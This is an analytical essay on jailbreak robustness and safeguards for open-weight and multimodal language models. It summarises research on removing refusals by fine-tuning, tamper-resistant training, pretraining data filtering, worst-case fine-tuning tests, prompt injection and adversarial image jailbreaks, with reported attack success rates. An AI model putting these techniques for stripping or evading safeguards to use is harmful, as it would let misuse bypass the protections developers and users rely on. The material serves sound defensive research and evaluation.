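Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and retrain it. After publishing the parameters, the developer can't ban a user, patch a jailbreak or recall the copies. An attacker with the parameters can use every attack that works through a chat window, and many more. Whether jailbreak robustness still matters depends on how much effort it takes to remove each kind of protection.

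### Why classifiers and refusals come off easily

A safeguard classifier protects a hosted model because the company runs both on its own computers, so every message has to pass through the classifier. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. They can skip even a linear probe, which reads the model's internal activations, because it is an extra calculation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules also fail, because the parameters are already public.

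Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the parameters. Refusal training does change the parameters, but only shallowly. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A model that learned virology in pretraining retains that knowledge after it is trained to refuse questions about it.

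Several teams showed in 2023 that a few steps of fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add that a few harmful examples can be enough to do this, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. A company that retrains a model on its own documents may therefore make it less safe by accident.

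Some attacks don't need any retraining. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested two such attacks, which take very little compute, against models with defences meant to survive fine-tuning. Success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI (November 2026) reported similar results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple jailbreak.

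### Fine-tuning closed models through a hosted service

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models by sending in training examples. The customer never receives the parameters, so the company can screen the examples before training. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejects the whole job if its filter flags a single example, and that the filter blocked the paper's early attacks.

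Screening training examples one at a time works only if the harm is visible in single examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), OpenAI's standard moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets the researchers built to corrupt a model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that moderation also failed to protect the strongest closed models that outsiders could fine-tune. After fine-tuning, these models gave specific, high-quality answers to nearly any harmful request.

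These results date from 2025, and companies may have tightened their screening since. A company that hosts the fine-tuned model can also test it before release, filter its inputs and outputs with classifiers, and shut it down, but it can do none of this for a model that people have downloaded.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to build protection that survives fine-tuning. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. The trainer first suppresses dangerous knowledge, then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model so that they fail. In simplified form, the trainer looks for

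min over θ of [ L_retain(θ) + λ · average over a of L_safety(a(θ)) ]

θ is the model's parameters, and a(θ) is what they become after a simulated attack a. L_retain measures damage to ordinary abilities, L_safety measures how much dangerous knowledge the attack recovers, and λ sets the balance between them. This resembles adversarial training for images, except that the simulated attacker changes the parameters instead of the input.

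*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that safeguards built with its method, TAR, withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and, in some tests, seemed to withstand thousands. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks with the original code, running each five times with different random seeds.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The protected model started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. In the original evaluation, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model.

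As with jailbreak attempts, a single failed run is weak evidence of security. The tests of RepNoise, another defence, had used no randomness. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the training data, the most successful of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates.

TAR also cut the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 74.4% to 4.8%, and often made it give nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions.

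Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. Under one standard rating, a safe must withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for models would be useful, but one person can retrain a model and share the result with everyone, while a thief has to open each safe separately.

Later tests have covered many more defences. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched for the most effective settings each time. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, some attacks left the model much less capable. One Qwen model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% when they optimised the attack only for harmful answers.

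Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of which used Circuit Breakers. TAR lowered the model's worst score by 0.12, but its general knowledge score had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In preliminary tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was less robust than the 8-billion-parameter version, reaching 0.93 under an attack that took the smaller model to 0.83.

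Some defences worked against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could protect companies that fine-tune on data containing a few bad examples, but the full-strength attack still raised the score to at least 0.82.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) attributes these failures to designers planning for attackers who are too limited. An attacker who has the parameters can always train for longer than the simulated attack did. The paper tested six defences on four models, and in all 72 runs the defended model was more harmful after three passes through the attack data than at release. The defences often delayed the damage, which has some value, but none gave lasting protection.

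### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the training data so that models wouldn't learn information they could later reveal. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch this way. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more selective version sent those documents to a classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

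The filtered models scored at chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that doesn't show the answer options side by side, with no observed loss of general ability. This version matters because a model can score 46% on the ordinary test by always picking the longest answer.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

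The attack was still small: it took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can probably manage a few thousand more. They expect data to be harder to obtain, since creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000. An attacker wouldn't need the tests and could collect some of the text from published papers, so that figure is probably too high for knowledge of this kind, though it could be far too low for secret or poorly documented methods.

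Filtering also fails if the attacker puts the missing information in the prompt. On 1,000 questions about biology papers, the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who already has the document gains little from the model. This is fair for simple facts, but less so for a novice who needs a long technical paper explained.

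In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the compute. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining.

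Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of a model's training data and found that it could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Developers can therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER* by actively training against the unwanted subject. They removed the 20% of text with the most medical content, then used some of it as a negative example during pretraining. In simplified form, the two kinds of training step are

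ordinary step: θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(retained text)

suppression step: θ_new = θ + c · η · ∇L(removed medical text)

where L is the error in predicting the next token, η is the step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. The ordinary step makes the model better at predicting text, and the suppression step makes it worse at predicting medical text. One suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones was enough.

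The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model was fine-tuned on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The last column assumes 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio the researchers used.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Second figure as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 0.017% |
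| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.010% |

Suppression's advantage over filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold as the models got larger. However, Glarou and Jaggi call the attack budgets small. The budgets didn't grow as a share of pretraining, and two million tokens is only a few dozen books.

Different tests probably explain most of the apparent contradiction between these figures and *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, but answering questions requires knowing the facts. The models and subjects also differ, so the two studies can't settle how much fine-tuning a filtered frontier model would withstand.

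O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking may be a hard case because it depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding skills. FAR.AI's 99.4% figure shows that the model's refusals are weak, but the filtering may still have worked, because a model can agree to help with a cyberattack and be bad at it.

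### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing a model, developers can also measure what an attacker could achieve with it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence in mid-2025 that developers of open-weight models did this thoroughly. A month later, OpenAI published such a test of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and over a million dollars for compute, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, while its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for cybersecurity, with 264 hacking challenges.

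On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The retrained version beat the human experts' baseline of 20%, but it couldn't match experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and about the same as o3 on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

Training for cybersecurity barely helped. The small improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which a little specialist training doesn't fix.

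OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the retrained gpt-oss. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests, so the company decided that the release added little risk.

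Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and that they didn't try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of small, individually acceptable increases in capability can still reach a dangerous level.

The test also shows that partial filtering can have little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction.

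### What the attacker has to supply

The protections differ most in what an attacker needs to get past them.

| Protection | What defeats it | What the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifier | Running the model without it | Nothing |
| Trained refusals | Simple attacks or brief fine-tuning | Very little compute, at most a few examples |
| Tamper-resistant training | Longer or repeated fine-tuning | Some compute and basic skill |
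| Filtered pretraining data | Fine-tuning on the missing subject, or documents in the prompt | Relevant data, and expertise to select it |
| Lack of general ability | Extensive further training, if anything | Large amounts of compute, specialist data and a skilled team |

Protections that rely only on attackers lacking compute or fine-tuning skills are likely to weaken as compute gets cheaper and those skills spread. Data and expertise about weapons are harder to get, so filtering weapons-related material out of the training data is the most promising protection a developer can build into an open-weight model, despite its limits.

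The table also describes only the first attacker. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Later attackers can download these without having the data or skill needed to make them.

### Do open weights make jailbreak robustness irrelevant?

A company may spend heavily to make its closed model resist jailbreaks, but a criminal can download an open model and remove its refusals instead. If this works as well, the company's defences have protected only its reputation. This argument assumes that open models are capable enough for the crime, that the criminal can run and modify them, and that closed models offer no extra help.

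Open models are capable enough to be used for many crimes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's closed models profitable. Those tasks are much harder than writing a convincing fraudulent email.

For the most dangerous uses, it matters how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so there is no sign that the gap is closing quickly. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to an October 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

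*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar result using a different index. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60. A lag of a few months can therefore still mean a considerable difference in ability.

These gaps are short compared with the time since the first warnings. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" risk for biology in July 2025. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would have matched its general capability by early 2026. OpenAI's classification was precautionary, and general indexes may be a poor guide to capability in biology, but even in that field the premise that open models are capable enough is becoming harder to reject.

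It is mostly true that criminals can run and modify open-weight models, though the largest are somewhat harder to handle. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1.5 terabytes. That would fill the memory of at least six of the largest current graphics processors, and retraining needs more. This is too much for a home computer but not for a rented server. Nobody knows how the cost of undoing safeguards will grow with model size, which *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls a strategic crux.

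The strongest models are closed, so an attacker who wants the best available help finding software vulnerabilities has a reason to use one. The premise that closed models offer no extra help is therefore the weakest in the argument. Robust safeguards keep that attacker perhaps half a year behind, and defenders can use that time to find and fix vulnerabilities with the stronger model.

The delay before open models catch up with closed ones is useful only if the closed models' safeguards hold in the meantime. An expert who can jailbreak a closed model in a day doesn't have to wait for an open one. The delay's usefulness also depends on what people do with it. Six months is long enough to patch a lot of software but short for developing vaccines or improving laboratory security. The protection ends separately for each ability, when an open model reaches the same level.

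The objection therefore holds for misuse that open models can already assist well, where a closed model's refusals do little to reduce the total harm, but not for abilities that only the newest closed models have. Moonshot's stated policy partly reflects this distinction, since the company says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability." If other developers adopt this policy and the filtering works, closed models' safeguards will remain useful for longer.

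### Users of open models need protection too

In the attacks described so far, the attacker runs the model, but in prompt injection the person running it is the victim. A stranger who hides instructions in an email can't retrain the user's copy of the model or switch off its classifier, and the user wants those safeguards to work.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist prompt injection as well as to refuse harmful requests. Open weights give the attacker one advantage for prompt injection: a private copy of the model to practise on, with full access to its gradients. This is close to the threat model researchers use for image classifiers.

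A company that offers a chatbot built on an open-weight model can screen customers' messages just as the developer of a closed model would, because customers use the model only through the chat window. The company should still retest the model after any fine-tuning, because even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

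## Whether jailbreak robustness is the same problem

A jailbreak fits the usual definition of an adversarial example, because someone deliberately alters an input to make a model give an output it shouldn't. But better resistance to jailbreaks counts as progress on the adversarial robustness problem as it stood in 2021 only if the two problems have more in common than this definition.

| | Image classifiers | Jailbreaks |
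|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | Help that the developer wants the model to refuse |
| What counts as success | The label differs from the correct one | A judge rates the answer as harmful |
| Permitted change | Up to a fixed limit, such as 8/255 per colour value | Any text, over any number of turns |
| Attacker's access | Usually the whole network, including gradients | Prompts and answers for hosted models; everything, including retraining, for open-weight models |
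| Search for attacks | A program follows the gradient | People and language models rewrite prompts |
| Proofs | Possible for small changes | Possible only for a limited number of edits, which leaves out most rewordings |

The lack of a limit on the input is the most important difference, and it follows from the goal. An image classifier f is robust on a picture x with correct label y if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

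A language model g is robust to jailbreaks if

g(x) is not in H for every input x

where H is the set of harmful answers. The image condition needs a limit because a large enough change turns a cat into a dog, and then the label should change too. The jailbreak condition needs no limit, because bomb instructions are harmful whatever the prompt was.

The jailbreak condition also depends on H, which nobody has defined precisely. A model that refuses everything meets the condition, so researchers need a separate test of usefulness. Robust accuracy doesn't need one because it counts only correct labels.

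### The case that jailbreaks are a new problem

The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first posted in 2025, makes the fullest case that the problems differ. Its four co-authors include Nicholas Carlini, who also co-wrote the 2021 list. They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers, and they fear that another decade of work could produce little progress. They identify seven difficulties, six of which apply to jailbreaks. The other, the blurred boundary between pieces of training data, matters more for privacy research.

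Defining a successful jailbreak is hard even for people. Someone without specialist knowledge often can't tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work. It is also unclear which prompts should count as attacks, since a model that repeats harmful text the user has just supplied gives the user nothing new.

The attacker's powers are also harder to define for language models, because they may include retraining the model. Retraining an image classifier until it mislabels everything would be pointless, but a language model retrained to answer harmful questions is useful to the attacker even if it gets worse at everything else.

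Attacks are harder to automate on text than on images because words can't change by tiny amounts. Automated text attacks often have to optimize for a rough proxy for a harmful answer, and Rando and colleagues note that people still found better attacks than programs did. This also makes defense harder, because adversarial training needs a program that reliably finds strong attacks. Proofs of robustness also have little basis without a clear limit on what the attacker can do.

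A defence can get a nearly perfect score in evaluation if its output filter resembles the judge, because both will then miss the same harmful answers. Unannounced updates to closed models also make evaluation harder.

The claim that people find the best attacks is the most dated, now that the UK AI Security Institute has a program that generates universal jailbreaks. The difficulties in defining harm and limiting the attacker will probably last longer, because they don't depend on how good attack programs are.

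### Four objections

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their view, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They largely accept this description. Researchers could have studied toy jailbreak problems, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues think that was a mistake if the aim is scientific understanding, because researchers who can't solve small, precise problems have little hope of solving large, vague ones. They still see value in showing that a real system is vulnerable when the harm is clear.

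In image classification, solving toy problems has only partly helped with harder ones, which weakens this reply. Classifiers trained against one kind of small change to an image are much less robust to other kinds. A toy jailbreak problem would make progress easier to measure, but the defences that solved it might not protect a real chatbot.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks, because a classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never give that label to a cat, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so no single answer need be one of the forbidden outputs. They also compare defences that look for harmful activity inside a language model with older detectors for adversarial images, which attackers learned to bypass. The later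 re-attack on Circuit Breakers supports this comparison. Language models do have the advantage that they can decline doubtful requests, while classifiers on RobustBench have to choose a label.

Some researchers think several imperfect safeguards may be enough when combined. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but object that their complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous testing. Their objection is a good reason to give independent testers more access, but it doesn't show that the safeguards fail.

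The last objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true of typical attacks, but say that worst-case security has "barely improved". The UK institute's results fit both statements, since its experts have broken every system they tested but needed far longer for a newer model, at least for biological misuse. The distinction between typical and worst cases leaves out how much effort an attack takes. Little has changed since 2021 if a secure system is one that no attack can break, but at least one company has made progress on biological misuse if it is enough that an expert can't break the system within an hour.

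### The case for continuity

Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of Rando's co-authors, also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* with Nasr and others. It calls jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same" problems that researchers had studied for a decade. The two papers mostly address different questions. Nasr and colleagues discuss how to test a defence, and the old rule that the attacker must know the defence and adapt to it applies equally well to text. Rando and colleagues discuss whether researchers can define the problem and measure progress on it.

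Nasr and colleagues also suggest a different reading of one row of the table. In ordinary computer security, people find most new attacks, using programs as tools. Image classifiers were unusual because a simple program that needed little computation could attack them far better than any person. Researchers expected the same kind of program to work on language models, but the results were disappointing. So the prominence of human attackers makes jailbreaks different from image attacks, but quite similar to the rest of computer security.

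The 2021 list also supports continuity, since it includes research on visible and unforeseen attacks. Jailbreaks are visible, and a newly invented one is by definition unforeseen. In the 2022 follow-up, Hendrycks and a co-author expected threat models to become broader and advised making "minimal assumptions" about the adversary, so they counted attackers without a fixed limit as part of the problem.

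### Robustness, monitoring or alignment

Even so, some jailbreak defences seem to fit better under other headings in the 2021 list. Under "Monitoring", Hendrycks and colleagues included detecting malicious use, such as research on new weapons or cyberattacks. They suggested that a detector could trigger a fail-safe and flag the case for human review, which is a good description of a safeguard classifier.

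They also came close to predicting jailbreaks when they warned that future models might make it easy to produce instructions for building bombs "when prompted carefully". This warning is also under "Monitoring", in a passage about capabilities that developers don't know their models have. They advised finding and removing such capabilities, and checking that the capabilities were gone and not just hidden. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data therefore belongs under "Monitoring" too.

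Refusal training fits best under "Alignment", which covers giving models good goals and teaching them to respect constraints. If each defence belonged under only one heading, hardly any recent work on jailbreaks would count as adversarial robustness.

The 2022 post gives a good reason to reject such a strict division. It treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Alignment reduces hazards that come from the model itself, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, and robustness reduces vulnerability to hazards from elsewhere, such as a person with a jailbreak. The post also notes that monitoring systems have to withstand adversaries. A safeguard classifier faces the same problem as the malware detector that Hendrycks and colleagues used in 2021 to motivate work on robustness, because attackers disguise inputs to get past both.

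It therefore makes more sense to categorise results than defences. A model that refuses a plain request for help with a weapon demonstrates successful alignment, and one that still refuses when the request is disguised also demonstrates robustness. Similarly, a classifier that catches undisguised misuse is good monitoring, and one that also catches disguised misuse is robust.

A model can be aligned enough to refuse harmful requests made directly but not robust enough to refuse them under a jailbreak. In FAR.AI's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request for dangerous help but complied with most of them under a simple jailbreak. Reporting only a combined refusal rate can hide this gap. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues also argue that jailbreak research entangles alignment with robustness, and they call for goals that are easier to measure (*Adversarial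 Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, 2025).

### Adversarial images for language models

Many language models now accept images, so an attacker can jailbreak them with the same method used against image classifiers. The attacker follows a gradient to adjust the image's pixel values, but aims for a harmful answer instead of a wrong label.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found that altered images easily made models produce harmful text, while the text attacks of the time often failed. Using brute force, they also found harmful text inputs that those attacks had missed, and they conjectured that better text attacks would eventually give the same control as images. This had largely come true by 2025, when adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.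 Those attacks relied mainly on search and reinforcement learning rather than gradients.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with more than 40 open models. An image optimised against a model always jailbroke that model, and the same image worked for many harmful requests. The optimisation took fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training.

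Attacking through images separates two of the difficulties that Rando and colleagues describe, finding a jailbreak and measuring its success. Searching for jailbreaks in text is hard because text is made of separate words. The search becomes easy again when the attacker can adjust an image's colour values, even though the goal is still a harmful answer. Measuring success remains just as hard because it depends on the output, and Schaeffer and colleagues still needed a language model to judge how harmful and helpful the answers were.

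### Attacks from a distance

An attacker who can't access a closed model's gradients can optimise an image against an open model and hope that it transfers. Transfer is common between image classifiers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found almost none for image jailbreaks, except between near-copies of a model. Images optimised against eight different models at once worked on all eight but on no others. When the target differed from the attacked model only in having some extra training data, the image raised the target's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was optimised against. An attack on eight very similar models transferred almost perfectly.

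Later work has had more success. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that images made on an open model drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o in 17% of attempts on average, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30% and from Gemini 1.5 Pro in 35%. These rates include any unsafe answers that the models would have given with an ordinary picture. But an earlier attack averaged 6% to 12% on the same models, so the new images probably account for most of the effect. The permitted change was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and all three models date from 2024.

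Making a closed-source model misdescribe a picture seems easier. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with 100 image pairs.

| Permitted change | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

The original problem therefore still exists in recent commercial models, even when the attacker can't see their gradients. Newer generations may be somewhat more robust, since *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found GPT-5 models more resistant than GPT-4.1 to a related attack on pictures and their captions.

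Perhaps an attacker can cause a wrong description by fooling only the part of the model that processes images, while a harmful answer also depends on how the language model responds. This guess fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks didn't transfer even between models with the same vision network.

### An old defence against a new harm

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether adversarial training on images also protects against image jailbreaks. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that normally uses an image encoder called CLIP to convert pictures into input for its language model. They replaced CLIP with an encoder of the same size from AdvXL, the method behind the 2024 jump in ImageNet robustness. The new encoder had been trained on web images altered by adversarial attacks, along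 with their captions, but not against jailbreaks.

The attacker had full access to each model and combined altered images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. The table shows how many answers an automated classifier rated as toxic.

| Image encoder | Change up to 16/255 | Up to 64/255 | Up to 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE, a version of CLIP with light adversarial training | 274 | 299 | 626 |
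| AdvXL | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXL, with adversarial training of the language model too | 196 | 252 | 261 |

Against image perturbations of up to 16/255, the defences cut toxic answers by about two-thirds, and almost all of the reduction came from changing the encoder. This is the clearest evidence that progress on image robustness can also reduce jailbreaks.

The exact numbers are less reliable. An attacker who may change each value by 64 can still use any image permitted at 16, so a larger limit should never produce fewer toxic answers. With CLIP it produced 70 fewer, so the attack wasn't finding the most harmful images. A better attack might narrow the gap between the encoders. The results don't include unaltered pictures, so some of the 196 toxic answers may not have been caused by the attack. The test also measured toxic language, which is a milder harm than help with a weapon.

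Malik and colleagues also tried a smaller encoder, adversarially trained only on ImageNet. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, its average captioning score was 7.3, compared with 41.6 for the AdvXL encoder and 1.1 for CLIP. The encoders differ in size and training data, but the result suggests robustness as an ImageNet classifier may do little for a chatbot unless the training also connects pictures with language.

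Adversarially training the language model while keeping CLIP as the encoder also failed. The captioning score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it was zero under the strongest attack.

Another result closely resembles the history of image defences. Adding random noise to each image made the model with CLIP look about as robust as the adversarially trained ones, even when the attacker averaged gradients over the noise. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this protection doesn't hold against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access.

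Limiting the size of the change makes less sense for image jailbreaks than for classifiers, because a user who wants a forbidden answer can upload any picture and has no reason to hide the alteration. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models with images whose content was plainly visible. They found that safety training on text didn't automatically carry over to harmful intent expressed in pictures. Classifiers that checked the models' answers helped. Adversarial training against small changes isn't designed for these attacks and is better suited to prompt injection, where a stranger's picture has to look normal to the user.

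### Three ways to score progress

A verdict on the years since 2021 depends on which results count. The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule | Evidence it admits | Evidence it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp rule: only robustness to small, measured changes | Image leaderboards, certificates, image scaling experiments, small-change attacks on language models that accept images | Text jailbreaks and visible changes to pictures |
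| List rule: everything Hendrycks and colleagues included under adversarial robustness | All of the above, plus visible and unforeseen attacks, attackers with few queries, and defences that change in use | Refusals of undisguised requests and removal of dangerous knowledge |
| Outcome rule: any reduction in what attackers achieve | Anything that leaves attackers with less, including filtered training data, secrecy and restricted access | Gains in robustness that make no difference to real attackers |

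The ℓp rule gives the most reliable comparison over time, because the perturbation limit and the test images stay the same. But it reduces the whole subject to one simplified problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues specifically warned against. A model could get a perfect score under this rule and still give bomb-making instructions when a user rephrases the question.

The list rule is the fairest test of the 2021 forecast, because it uses the description that came with the forecast. It is also demanding, because a low success rate on a fixed set of known jailbreaks is weak evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks. Re-attacks and expert red teaming should count for much more. But the rule has no single score, so two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about how much a gain against visible attacks should make up for a stalled leaderboard.

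The outcome rule is closest to what the public cares about, but it needs a baseline. Compared with 2021, attackers have gained, because language models could give little help with a cyberattack then, and someone who jailbreaks one in 2026 can achieve far more. Safeguards look successful only when a model is compared with the same model without them. The rule also rewards measures that don't make models harder to fool, so a company could get the best possible score by withdrawing its model from public use.

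Using the outcome rule to score the 2021 forecast would change what the forecast was about, because Hendrycks and colleagues made it about adversarial robustness and put the detection of misuse under another heading. Safeguard classifiers have since produced some of the most encouraging results, so anyone choosing a rule now has an obvious reason to prefer this one. The choice is easier to defend if the same person also counts the unfavorable results that fall under it, such as open-weight models that lose their refusals after brief retraining.

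The outcome rule is legitimate for a different question, which is whether companies are making their models harder to misuse. Some of the same evidence also counts under the list rule. If a safeguard classifier catches a request that an attacker has disguised in a new way, the system has become more robust in the 2021 sense. But if a model can't help because its developers filtered the relevant biology out of its training data, the model is no harder to fool, even though the attacker has achieved less.
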